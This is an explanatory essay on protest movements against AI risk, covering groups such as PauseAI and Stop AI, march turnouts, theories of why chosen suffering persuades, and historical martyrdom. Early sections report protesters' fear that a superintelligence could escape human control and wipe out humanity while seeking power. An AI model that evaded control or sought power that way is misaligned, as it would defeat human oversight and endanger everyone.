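# Protest and civil disobedience over AI risk: precedents, status concerns and evidence of persuasion

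## Who protests over AI risk, what they demand and how protest could work

Since 2023 a small movement has used marches, pickets, hunger strikes and blockades to press AI companies and governments to stop or slow the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its founders fear that such systems will escape human control and could kill everyone. The movement began with a handful of people outside company offices in Brussels and London. By late 2026 its largest marches drew between several hundred and a thousand people. The groups behind them still disagreed about what to demand and whether to break the law.

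Protest here means public action, by one person or many, that aims to show dissent, whether or not it is legal. Civil disobedience is a narrower kind of protest in which people openly, nonviolently and deliberately break a law to press for a change in law or policy, and usually accept arrest. For example, sitting down in a company's doorway and waiting for the police is civil disobedience, but marching along a route agreed with the police is only protest.

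AI risk means the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe or human extinction, as distinct from harms already under way, such as job losses. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Protesters worry mostly about what comes after it, first artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly human-level, and then superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. In an interview in Yeni Şafak, Chris, a 33-year-old on a London march in November 2026, said he thought a superintelligence might wipe out human life while seeking power or pursuing whatever it took its instructions to be. He admitted that this sounds "very crazy and very science fiction".

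### The groups and their demands

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, after putting his job on hold because he was worried about extinction. The group's first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, traces the name to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023, and says the institute is now the group's largest single funder.

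PauseAI has since become a federation. Joseph Miller, who directs the British chapter, explains in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that the national chapters are separate legal bodies that raise their own money, while PauseAI Global helps start new ones and coordinates them. PauseAI US, which Holly Elmore runs from Berkeley, is fully independent. The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year to run. Miller counts about 20 volunteers who do more than three hours of behind-the-scenes work a month, and perhaps 100 people who fairly reliably turn up when asked.

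PauseAI wants a global pause on frontier development, under an international agency that would decide when developers could safely build stronger systems. Any large enough group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman system. Miller thinks states could enforce such a deal because the supply chain for AI chips is concentrated. He leaves drafting the treaty to others and in the meantime backs smaller measures, such as making developers liable for harm their systems cause.

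The group uses only lawful tactics, and it split over this. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both then involved in PauseAI, wanted to break the law openly. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 the pair launched Stop AI, whose members later blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Reichstadter also fasted outside Anthropic's offices in 2025, and Stop AI says it removed both founders that year. Both groups reject violence, but they weigh the drawbacks of law-breaking differently. Elmore's group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid being associated with extreme views.

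Even lawful marching was a departure for AI safety advocates, who had traditionally worked from the inside, with labs, research centres and think tanks. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), they had been cautious about campaigning partly because they wanted to be taken seriously.

Stop AI wants a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI. Its members argue that no experiment could show that such a system will stay safe forever, so no amount of research would justify building one. Under their written proposal, governments would also destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, starting with those that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. They would also ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Stop AI then proposes lowering the training limit to 10¹² operations, supposedly to leave room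 for specialised tools. A modern graphics card performs that many in under a second, so the limit would rule out almost every neural network in practical use. Stop AI justifies the number by comparing it with the speed of an IBM computer from 2011, apparently confusing operations per second with total operations.

Stop the AI Race asks for much less. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025, leads the group. Its website lists a single demand, reproduced in Financial Express (2026), that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. Making the pause conditional answers the familiar objection that a company which stops alone hands the lead to a rival, since no company would have to pause until all the others had made the same promise. The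 weak point is that somebody would have to decide whether those promises were credible. *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* (Hindustan Times) reports that the group also wants an international agreement that covers China. Existing systems would stay in use, and researchers would move to narrower applications and to safety.

Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug in Britain at the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. The group wants binding citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make decisions about AI that the government must carry out. Members write in the group's *About Us* that they are neither against tech nor "anti-AI". Their complaints, set out in *Let People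 Control AI*, concern misinformation, surveillance, copyright and data centres, most of which fall outside AI risk as defined above.

These demands lead to different outcomes. PauseAI would lift its pause once developers could prove a system safe and keep it under democratic control, while Stop AI would never lift its ban. A citizens' assembly could vote for either, or for continued development with better copyright law. These differences are less clear at protests. When PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug marched together in London on 28 February 2026, their coalition asked the government for binding assemblies and a global pause on frontier research (MLex, *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt*, 2026). In its press release for the same march, PauseAI (2026) instead asked company heads to support a pause publicly.

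By autumn 2026 the coalitions were even broader. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* asked Americans to walk out on 20 October, and its partners included Stop the AI Race, the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and National Nurses United. Protests followed in more than 50 US cities, according to a France 24 report cited in UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development*. In local news reports, few of the people quoted talked about extinction. Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins* reported that the organiser at the Colorado School of Mines, an environmental engineering student, spoke about cheating on homework, the climate and a job market where programmers are no longer in demand. In Boston a teachers' union leader asked for "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House*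 (2026). The number of people at an AI protest is therefore only an upper limit on how many people there fear catastrophe, and at some protests the true number is probably much lower.

### How many people march

Miller told Foot (2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*) that the first PauseAI protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind in 2023, consisted of Miller and one other campaigner. In May 2024 the group coordinated protests in thirteen countries, but the London one was tiny. Gordon (2024) covered the protests for TIME in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*.

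Three later marches were much bigger. In San Francisco on 11 July 2026, Trazzi led a crowd past the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. PauseAI and Stop AI both joined the coalition behind the march despite their split, and the police closed streets for the marchers, according to the German site rf-news (*San Francisco*). On 21 November, PauseAI UK marched from the BBC's London headquarters to Downing Street with placards such as "Just don't build AGI", A News reported (*London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns*, 2026). One marcher told the Russian news agency TASS that states should ban superintelligence as they once banned the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, the Russian outlet Подмосковье сегодня reported (*«Поставьте ИИ на паузу»*).

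Two weeks later Pull the Plug led its "March Against the Machines" from the same starting point. LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026) lists Amnesty International UK and Black Lives Matter UK among more than 30 partner organisations. Some marchers wanted a halt to new data centres, according to ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues'* (2026), and others carried giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

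| Date | Place | Organiser | Turnout | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | London | PauseAI | about 20 | comment on Miller |
| June 2025 | London | PauseAI | a few dozen; estimates run from 40 to 75 | Transformer; comment on Miller |
| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | about 300 at the peak; 500 over the whole day by Pull the Plug's count | Transformer |
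| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | nearly 200 by the organiser's count | Financial Express |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race and allies | over 200; about 350; about 400 | Hindustan Times; rf-news; Financial Express |
| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | "hundreds"; about 1,000 | A News; Подмосковье сегодня and ETV Bharat |
| 5 December 2026 | London | Pull the Plug | "hundreds" | LaPresse; A News |

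All of these numbers are rough estimates. Reports of the July march differ by a factor of two, and the lowest figure comes from the San Francisco Chronicle, a local paper. Miller tries to estimate the largest number present at one moment, which he says is difficult partly because people come and go and because the February crowd was too large for one person to see all of it from any one spot. The November count of 1,000 comes from a reporter who was there, but other outlets reported only hundreds, so it is best treated as the top of a range.

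Miller wrote in early 2026 that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had been doubling roughly every seven months. A commenter objected that the February figure combined two organisations. He estimated that 20, 20, 40 and 150 people came specifically for a pause at four London protests between November 2023 and February 2026, which is not clearly exponential growth. Miller accepted most of this, though he thought 150 was too low, and said he had not meant the seven months to be precise. The march on 21 November is a rough test. Doubling every seven months would bring attendance to about 710 by then if it started from 300, or about 360 if it started from 150. A turnout in the "hundreds" would fit either projection, and 1,000 would exceed both.

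Organisers cannot take all the credit for that, because the news had changed in between. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reports that in September an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and that the warning brought campaigners to Downing Street. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days, according to Foot. But signing up is easy, and a Stop the AI Race rally outside a technology conference in San Francisco the same week drew about two dozen people, according to Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026).

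The AI protests are very small compared with the large marches of the same period. London police estimated that more than 50,000 people joined a march against the far right in March 2026, and its organisers claimed half a million, according to *Λονδίνο*, on the Greek site Dnews. Even the police figure is fifty times the highest estimate for any march in the table. The "No Kings" protest against President Trump in Washington in October 2025 drew perhaps more than 200,000 people, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Protesters Increasingly Reject Political Violence, 'No Kings' Survey Finds*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) repeated the organisers' estimate that 8 million people joined the third round of those protests, held across the United States in March 2026.

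Some campaigners think small marches can do harm. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone on Earth. On the book's website, in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, they ask supporters to pledge to march in Washington for an international treaty against building one. They write that marches "can send the wrong message if they're small", and they will set a date only after 100,000 people have pledged. The People's March in Washington in January 2025 drew at least that many, according to Brookings' *What we learned from the People's March about attitudes toward political violence* (2025).

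The same page lists 1,056 pledges, about 1 per cent of the number needed before the organisers set a date. The wording may be part of the problem. In a forum thread, *Conditional Kickstarter for the "Don't Build It" March*, one person who had pledged despite disagreeing with the book suspected that its claim of certain doom deters others who also oppose building superintelligence. Instead of waiting for enough pledges to hold a large march, PauseAI UK holds small ones in the hope that each will bring more people to the next.

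### How protest might work

Miller describes two ways his chapter could win. In the first, it becomes a lobby modelled on the American sugar industry, with 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 20 in each parliamentary constituency, who write to their MP and attend meetings together. In the second, it becomes a mass movement. Protests keep doubling until an AI disaster short of extinction frightens the public, a million people march on Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to open talks on a global pause.

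The commenter who questioned the growth figures also tried to estimate the probability of the mass-movement scenario. He gave a 0.5 chance that the doubling continues, 0.1 that a big enough disaster comes as a warning, and 0.1 that the government then acts, which multiply to 0.5 per cent. Miller put the chance of a warning disaster at 0.3 and objected that the last two terms are not independent, since a government is far more likely to act just after a disaster. With Miller's 0.3 and a last term of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the product would be 7.5 per cent. None of these numbers is based on data, but comparing them shows that the disagreement is mostly about what governments do after an accident, and much less about how fast marches grow.

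Stop AI's proposal relies on research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth in which peaceful campaigns that engaged 3.5 per cent of a population very often succeeded. In the United States that would be about 12 million people, about 50 per cent more than the organisers' own estimate for the largest "No Kings" day. The research also concerned campaigns to overthrow governments, whereas Stop AI wants a policy from a government that stays in place. The group justifies the comparison by calling the US government tyrannical for failing to protect people from AI, but winning a policy is still a different task from overthrowing a government.

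Aleesa Carbo, a student and AI researcher who joined the July march in San Francisco, said that demonstrations alone may not be enough but could prompt people to contact their representatives, according to the Hindustan Times.

Accounts like these combine several routes to influence, which can succeed or fail separately. Protest may signal sincerity, because someone insincere would avoid giving up their time, liberty or food for a cause. It may persuade people who see or read about it that the fear is reasonable. It may raise salience, so that people who already favour tighter control of AI think about it more often and give it more weight when they vote. It may put direct pressure on executives or legislators, if they come to expect that they will lose staff, reputation or votes by ignoring the protesters. It may also recruit, by bringing together worried people who then lobby and organise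 the next march.

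## Why chosen suffering can persuade, and what it cannot prove

Workers on strike put pressure on an employer by costing it money. They lose wages too, but would happily let a wealthy supporter cover their pay. Hunger strikers could not accept similar relief, because their protest depends on their going hungry.

In *When Costs are Benefits*, the sociologist Biggs (2014) uses the example of the strike to distinguish a kind of protest that ordinary bargaining does not explain. Biggs calls it communicative suffering, meaning hardship that protesters seek because the hardship itself conveys their message. Coercion works by making an opponent lose more by holding out than by giving in, whereas communicative suffering harms the protesters and need not harm the opponent at all.

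Chosen suffering also differs from symbolism. In Bombay in 1930, during the boycott of foreign cloth, a woman picketing a shop failed to talk a customer out of his purchase. She stabbed her own arm and bled on the cloth, and he gave it up almost in tears. Red paint would have ruined the cloth just as well and carried the same symbolism, but it would not have hurt her.

Many protests mix suffering with coercion. Indian picketers lay down in front of delivery vehicles, so drivers had to choose between stopping and running them over. People who block an office door and wait for the police give the company a milder version of that choice.

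### Two messages, three audiences

Biggs thinks observers can take two messages from suffering. The first, "voluntary sacrifice", is that a person has deliberately chosen something that will hurt them and help a collective cause. The second, "unequal harm", is that somebody with power over the protester has hurt them and the protester has not hit back.

Gandhi's 1930 campaign against the British salt tax in India used both. It began with a march to the coast, where Gandhi would break the law by collecting salt. The organisers chose a twenty-four-day march over a five-day one, and Gandhi and about eighty followers walked more than two hundred miles. When some followers trucked in fresh milk, he told them off for extravagance. Nobody attacked the marchers, so the march involved only voluntary sacrifice. More than ten thousand people travelled to the coast to welcome them.

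Gandhi then announced that his followers would occupy the salt works at Dharasana. Their leaders warned them that the police would beat them and that they must not resist. The American journalist Webb Miller watched the police strike them down with steel-shod bamboo sticks as they walked forward, and he reported that not one man raised an arm to protect himself. The marchers had chosen to come, but it was the police who inflicted the unequal harm. The British authorities blocked Miller's telegram, but more than 1,300 newspapers eventually printed his account.

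The effect depends on who is watching. Biggs distinguishes constituents, whom the movement claims to speak for and who already lean its way, from publics, who stand outside the conflict, and from the authorities. He lists seven effects:

| Audience | What they perceive | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Constituents | Unequal harm | Empathy with the victims and anger at whoever hurt them |
| Constituents | Voluntary sacrifice | Gratitude, and a feeling that they should contribute too |
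| Constituents | Voluntary sacrifice | Trust that the protesters, and above all the leaders, are committed |
| Publics | Unequal harm | Doubt that the regime is legitimate |
| Publics | Voluntary sacrifice | Respect for the protesters as brave, and so as worthy |
| Authorities | Unequal harm | Shame |
| Authorities | Voluntary sacrifice | Recognition that punishment will not deter the protesters |

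Gandhi and Martin Luther King hoped that chosen suffering would convert their opponents, but Biggs considers its effects on authorities minor. One senior English police officer in Bombay felt physically sick whenever he faced a large nonviolent demonstration, though never at a riot. He resigned in 1930 but still believed in British rule. At Dharasana, the protesters' lack of resistance enraged the police, who kept injuring men they had already disabled.

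Chosen suffering can also persuade the public by giving people information. Before 1960, shops in the American South sold goods to black customers but would not serve them a meal. Segregationists defended this as the merchant's right to choose customers, and white readers in the North had no easy way to tell how much the rule hurt. When black protesters accepted two months in jail for trying to buy lunch, they gave those readers evidence of how much the rule mattered to them.

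This explanation applies poorly to AI risk. Biggs writes in *Self-inflicted suffering as protest* that suffering can signal "commitment or deprivation". The lunch-counter protesters knew their own deprivation better than anyone else did. Someone who fasts over AI can show commitment, but the catastrophe they fear is in the future and would affect everybody, so being a potential victim gives them no special knowledge of it. Nor has the company visibly hurt them. Unless guards or police use force, the table's entry on unequal harm does not apply. The public's respect for voluntary sacrifice also matters less, because Biggs thinks it counts where a regime justifies itself by calling the protesters inferior, which nobody says of people worried about AI. That leaves mostly gratitude and trust among constituents. If Biggs is right, a fast over AI should do more to mobilise people who are already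 worried than to persuade people who are not.

Biggs draws mainly on memoirs, letters and official papers. These show convincingly that protesters sought suffering and that officials sometimes feared it, but they don't measure how many observers changed their minds. Both movements also coerced their opponents, for instance by boycotting white businesses, and Biggs says plainly that suffering alone won neither Indian independence nor black Americans' freedom. Both movements also faced rulers who ultimately answered to voters with a free press.

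### What the observer already believes

Almost everyone in these audiences learned of the events through written accounts or pictures, and interpreted them through existing loyalties. Biggs singles out which side the observer identifies with and whether the observer thinks the regime and the cause are legitimate. In 1965 a white woman in Selma, Alabama, wrote to the President claiming that black leaders had bombed their own homes and churches and then blamed white Southerners. Hostile observers can accuse a hunger striker of eating in secret. Even when someone has indisputably died for a cause, they can call that person deranged or the dupe of an organisation.

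Organisers can make such readings harder. In Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference (SCLC), recruited large numbers of schoolchildren to march and fill the jails, partly because jailed adults could lose their jobs. Pictures of high-pressure hoses aimed at children also made it hard to see the confrontation as a fair fight. When the police brought out dogs, the SCLC's executive director, Wyatt Walker, was delighted. He kept saying "We've got a movement," according to James Forman, a fellow activist who was disgusted by the celebration.

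Delight like Walker's is risky to reveal, because observers who learn that protesters wanted the violence may feel manipulated. Organisers therefore tend to keep quiet about it. The journalist Negley Farson complained that papers reprinting his dispatches from India cut every paragraph explaining that the protesters had invited the beatings.

Protesters over AI risk are at a disadvantage here, because observers who find the idea of human extinction by AI absurd see no legitimate cause for a fast and can easily mistake it for a symptom of mental illness.

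### When the authorities decline to punish

If suffering helps protesters, their opponents have a reason not to inflict it. When Gandhi openly broke the salt law, the viceroy, Lord Irwin, held off arresting him, even though the British had already jailed other leaders for less prominent roles. Irwin admitted that this was "very illogical" but thought it had embarrassed Gandhi's side. The British eventually arrested Gandhi.

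Laurie Pritchett, the police chief of Albany, Georgia, carried the idea further when the SCLC campaigned there in 1961 and 1962. He promised to "out-nonviolent" the protesters, and his officers arrested them in an orderly way. Robert Kennedy, the US Attorney General, congratulated him. A court later offered King a $178 fine or 45 days in jail. King chose jail, but the mayor secretly arranged for someone to pay the fine. King concluded that the movement had gradually died for lack of a true confrontation and had won none of its demands.

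King's explanation is probably incomplete, since he had also made his own willingness to suffer less credible. After his first arrest in Albany, he told a reporter that he expected to spend Christmas in jail, but he posted bond two days later. Local leaders had told him that the city had made concessions, but the mayor promptly denied that it had. The black journalist Louis Lomax imagined people in Georgia concluding that their leaders would get them into trouble and then run off.

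Lai (2021), in *Civil Disobedience, Costly Signals, and Leveraging Injustice*, finds a philosophical puzzle in Pritchett's tactic. Lai argues that the state ought not to punish justified civil disobedience, but that punishment is most of what makes people take it seriously, so a state that did the right thing would weaken the protest. Some suffragettes had to attack and spit at policemen to get arrested. Critics can reply that illegality and disruption win attention even when nobody goes to prison, and that arrest and trial are hardships too. Lai accepts both points but doubts that they are enough, because publicity alone would make civil disobedience no better than an advertising campaign, and an arrest that everyone knows will lead to no punishment soon looks routine.

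### Costly signals

Lai borrows this reasoning from signalling theory, which economists and biologists developed separately. A costly signal is an act that observers take as sincere because an insincere person would not accept the hardship it involves. The economist Michael Spence applied the idea to job applicants. Anyone can tell an employer that they work hard, but finishing a difficult degree while holding down a full-time job is much easier for people who do work hard. The biologist Amotz Zahavi similarly explained the peacock's tail as a sign of strength, because a weak bird with such a tail would soon be eaten.

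A signal is informative about a hidden trait when sending it is worthwhile for people who have the trait but not for people who lack it (Brusse, Handfield and Zollman, 2022, *Explaining costly religious practices*). A gang tattoo can be a reliable signal even if it is almost no burden to a loyal member, because it could get a defector killed. Conversely, a very burdensome act carries no information about the trait if both kinds of people find it worth doing.

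Lai thinks jail and hunger work well as signals because rich and poor people value their freedom and health about equally, and because nobody can repay their loss. A donor can repay a fine, and could even pay people to break the law. But a short fast might also appeal to someone who mainly wants an audience. The more fame a protest brings, the more suffering it has to involve to deter that person.

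Researchers have tested only parts of this theory, mostly on religious practices. Brusse and colleagues list several studies in which people responded well to costly displays, for example by trusting those who donate or keep dietary rules. Only one of these studies showed that the display was reliable: people who attended synagogue more often also cooperated more in an economic game. In 2022 Brusse and colleagues knew of no data on whether observers think a display costs the committed less than the uncommitted. *Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius*, a later study, provides some of the missing data. Committed members saw greater benefits, especially supernatural ones, in a painful ritual, even though they rated its cost as high. The theory requires this pattern, but a ritual within a religious community differs greatly from a protest in front of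 strangers.

### Practising what one preaches

Signalling theory explains how observers sort sincere people from insincere ones, but not why they would then adopt the sincere person's beliefs. Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture evolves, proposed an answer in 2009. His theory of credibility-enhancing displays holds that people adopt a belief more readily from someone who acts on it at personal risk or sacrifice than from someone who only states it. In his example, a person insists that blue mushrooms are safe, and a listener becomes much more confident that they are after watching that person eat one.

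Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues tested the theory outside religion in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (Nature, 2018). They studied a campaign in 58 American towns in which volunteers encouraged their neighbours to install solar panels. Volunteers who had themselves installed panels through the programme recruited 62.8 per cent more residents than those who had not.

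The volunteers who had installed panels might have been keener to begin with. To check, the researchers used the suitability of each volunteer's roof, which affects whether a person can install panels but has little to do with enthusiasm. The effect remained. They also ran three randomised survey experiments with 1,805 people. In one, participants read a scenario in which they accidentally overheard a volunteer's private opinion of solar power. They were much more willing to install panels if the volunteer believed in them but had none than if the volunteer had them but did not believe in them. The installation had mattered mainly as evidence of what the volunteer believed.

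Other findings point the same way. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility* (2016) reports two large surveys in which how credible researchers seemed when they advised people to fly less and save energy at home depended on their own emissions. *Proximate and ultimate causes of supernatural beliefs* describes a cross-cultural study in which parents' religious displays predicted their children's supernatural beliefs better than thinking style or any other factor compared.

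Volunteers who put solar panels on their own roofs are doing exactly what they ask of others, and so is the person who eats the mushroom. A hunger striker outside an AI company shows conviction, but isn't asking the company or the public to fast. The nearest equivalent to the solar panels would be an engineer who resigns from a well-paid job building frontier AI and asks colleagues to do the same.

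The theory also implies that sacrifice does not prove a belief true. Displays persuade because they reveal what a person thinks, and a person can sincerely believe something false. In Henrich's model, a belief and the sacrificial practice it justifies can support each other until everyone in a population has adopted both, even if the belief is false. Brusse and colleagues stress that the practice can harm everyone who adopts it.

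### From sincere alarm to real danger

An example with invented numbers shows how much a long fast could change an observer's belief that a protester is sincere about AI risk. Suppose the observer initially thinks sincerity and insincerity equally likely, and that a sincere person is 20 times as likely as an insincere one to undertake such a fast. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, multiplies the odds of sincerity by 20. Odds of 1 to 1 become 20 to 1, which raises the probability of sincerity from 50 per cent to about 95 per cent.

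Suppose the same observer puts the chance that the danger is real at 10 per cent, which is odds of 1 to 9. People become sincerely alarmed about imaginary dangers as well as real ones, so the observer thinks sincere alarm is only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is imaginary. Seeing such alarm raises the odds to 1.2 to 9, or a chance of about 12 per cent.

Suffering more would barely help. The calculation gives 11.8 per cent if the alarm is certainly sincere, and 11.6 per cent after allowing for the remaining doubt about sincerity. A protester who fasted twice as long, or died, could remove only that doubt, which would add at most 0.2 percentage points.

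The result depends heavily on the 1.2, and a higher figure would be reasonable for some people. The clearest case is an employee who has seen unpublished safety tests. That employee would probably stay calm if the results were reassuring, so their alarm is stronger evidence that the results were worrying. If their alarm were five times as likely when the danger is real as when it is not, the observer's estimate would rise from 10 per cent to about 36 per cent. A figure above 1.2 would also suit a person with a good record of judging technical risks, or one with strong financial reasons to believe that everything is fine.

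A larger number of alarmed people can also be more persuasive, but only if they reached their views separately. If ten people had looked into the matter independently, and each person's alarm carried a ratio of 1.2, together they would move the observer to about 41 per cent. If all ten had read the same book and talked to one another, they would count for little more than one. Selection also weakens the evidence, because among millions of people someone will sincerely fear almost anything enough to go hungry over it. The observer therefore learns very little from news that a stranger somewhere is fasting.

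Lai partly answers this by arguing that people accept prison only if they expect others to find their case reasonable once they look at it, so the sacrifice also signals confidence that the case will survive scrutiny. That should raise the ratio somewhat, but sincere people who are wrong usually have the same confidence. A better defence of the fast is that it may get the observer to read the arguments for AI risk, which could move them much further than the protester's sincerity does.

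### Experts who get arrested

Climate science provides the closest available test of whether a personal sacrifice is more persuasive when an expert makes it. *Does climate activism undermine scientific credibility?* (Reynolds, 2024) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Ronald Friedman gave 303 students an article about heatwaves caused by falling wind speeds. Some read that police had arrested its author, an environmental scientist, for civil disobedience against fossil fuel companies. They rated the danger to human life higher than students who read that he raised funds for climate causes or only urged others to act, but they were no more willing to act themselves.

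A much larger experiment found no such effect. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, showed 2,856 American adults a description of a protest against oil and gas drilling, either a legal march or an action that ended in arrests. In some versions an environmental scientist endorsed the protest or took part in it, and in others only ordinary citizens did. The scientist's involvement changed neither support for drilling nor support for the activists.

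Both results can be right. Friedman's students were mostly left-leaning or moderate, and he asked them about an obscure danger that few could have had firm opinions about. Dablander and colleagues asked a broader sample about a policy that Americans have argued over for years. For people who have barely heard of AI risk, it may be closer to the wind speeds than to the policy, though probably not for long if the issue becomes partisan.

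An expert who takes part may also lose credibility. Dablander and colleagues found no such loss, but they compared a scientist who joined a protest with one who only endorsed it. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) used a scientist who stuck to research and teaching as the comparison. Its 636 American participants judged the scientist who engaged in civil disobedience less competent and more hypocritical, and trusted the scientist's field less. The effects were small, but they weaken the credibility that would make an expert's alarm informative.

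None of these scientists knew anything that the public could not look up, so the experiments don't show whether chosen suffering makes an insider more persuasive. The Anthropic researcher whose warning brought PauseAI UK a rush of sign-ups in September 2026 is closer to being such an insider, but that researcher had not gone hungry or been jailed.

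## What religious and environmental martyrs did for their causes

A martyr is someone whom others remember as having suffered or died for a cause. Tertullian made the best-known claim that martyrs help their cause about 1,800 years ago. In *The Apology*, he told the Roman governors who tried Christians that killing them was futile because "the blood of Christians is seed".

Tertullian argued that martyrdom won converts because onlookers who saw a Christian refuse to give in would wonder what lay behind it, look into the teaching and join. Cicero and Seneca had also urged their readers to bear pain bravely, but he thought they won fewer disciples because they taught only with words. His explanation is close to the modern theory of credibility-enhancing displays.

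Tertullian was not a neutral witness, since a governor who believed him would have stopped the executions. He also admitted that many pagans thought Christians a "desperate, reckless race", although they put up statues to heroes who had endured torture for their city. Whether they admired endurance depended on what they already thought of the cause.

### Few deaths and steady growth

The sociologist Rodney Stark defended a version of Tertullian's claim in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). He thought the Romans killed few Christians over three centuries, probably hundreds rather than thousands, and mostly targeted bishops and other prominent people. Ordinary members ran little risk, but they could point to leaders who had died rather than recant, which made the faith more believable. Stark added that the stigma of belonging kept out people who wanted the benefits of a close community without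 contributing to it.

He thought people mostly became Christians because friends and relatives already had, a pattern he had seen in his research on modern religious movements. He did not think executions converted crowds. He assumed 1,000 Christians in the year 40 and growth of 40 per cent a decade, so the number in year *t* is 1,000 × 1.4^((*t* − 40)/10).

| Year | Christians on Stark's curve | Share of an empire of 60 million |
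|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.002% |
| 100 | 7,500 | 0.01% |
| 200 | 218,000 | 0.4% |
| 250 | 1.2 million | 2% |
| 300 | 6.3 million | 10.5% |
| 350 | 33.9 million | 56% |

Growth of 40 per cent a decade is only about 3.4 per cent a year. A congregation of 30 would need a net gain of one member a year, including births, which is easy to imagine without miracles or mass conversions.

The starting figure is a guess. Ehrman, in *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, prefers to start with the 20 or so followers whom the New Testament describes, which requires growth of 56 per cent a decade to reach 6 million by the year 312. He suspects that Stark, an expert on the Mormons, liked 40 per cent because it resembled the Mormon growth rate. The later part of the curve has better support. Turchin compares it with the classicist Roger Bagnall's estimates for Egypt, which Stark learned of only several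 years after making his own. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, though Bagnall's are based on how many people in surviving documents had Christian names.

None of this shows that the martyrs mattered. Stark assumed a constant growth rate, so his curve would look the same if martyrs had won half the converts or none. If the curve is roughly right, the number of Christians had grown more than a thousandfold by 250, around the time the emperor Decius began the first empire-wide persecution. Most of the proportional growth therefore happened when killings were local and sporadic.

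Some converts left testimony. Justin, a philosopher whom the Romans executed around 165, wrote that while he was still a follower of Plato, he saw Christians face death without fear and concluded that the slanders about them must be false. His account matches the process Tertullian described, but Justin was unusually reflective and was explaining his conversion to critics.

A fairer test would include religions that had martyrs and still failed. Mani, who founded a rival faith in third-century Persia, died in a royal prison, and his followers commemorated his death every year. Roman emperors also persecuted them, before and after the empire became Christian. The faith spread as far as China but eventually died out. Japan had perhaps 300,000 Christians in the early seventeenth century. The shogun's government executed thousands of them and by the 1640s had ended open Christian worship, although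 small groups kept the faith in secret for two more centuries. Martyrdom did not make Christianity grow there, at least while the executions continued. Religions with martyrs seem to have been able to grow where repression was patchy and believers could keep meeting their neighbours.

### How retelling makes a martyr

Candida Moss, a historian of early Christianity, questions how much of the story happened. In the Publishers Weekly interview *Were Early Christians Really Persecuted?*, she says that martyr stories multiplied rapidly in the first three centuries and became more dramatic with retelling. Many contain historical errors that show their writers lived after the events. According to *The Myth of Persecution*, a Publishers Weekly review of her 2013 book, Moss considers only six accounts reliable and thinks later Christians altered even those to suit their theology.

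Scholars disagree about when the account of the death of Polycarp, an elderly bishop in what is now Turkey, was written. Many have treated it as an eyewitness report from the 150s. According to *The Myth of Persecution*, a critical review from The Gospel Coalition, Moss dates it to the third century, partly because it follows the Gospels' account of Jesus' death so closely. The resemblance doesn't settle the date, because a Christian who watched Polycarp die might well have described it in the terms of the Gospels.

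Other critics object to Moss's motive for writing the book. Garbarino, in *The Myth of Persecution*, accuses her of trying to erase persecution from history to make American politics more peaceful, and of dismissing the Roman historian Tacitus, who described Nero's killing of Christians in Rome. But The Christian Century's *The Myth of Persecution, by Candida Moss* notes that her basic position will surprise few historians. Stark, who thought far better of the martyrs, also believed there were few of them.

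Their disagreement matters more for anyone hoping to learn from the martyrs. Stark thinks real deaths persuaded people because the martyrs sacrificed so much. Moss agrees that martyr stories drew people into the faith, but if later writers invented or embellished those stories, the writers did most of the persuading. Readers who believed an invented story would have found it just as moving as a true one. Commonweal reports Moss's charge that Eusebius, the fourth-century bishop who collected many of the stories, used them against other Christians in disputes within the church.

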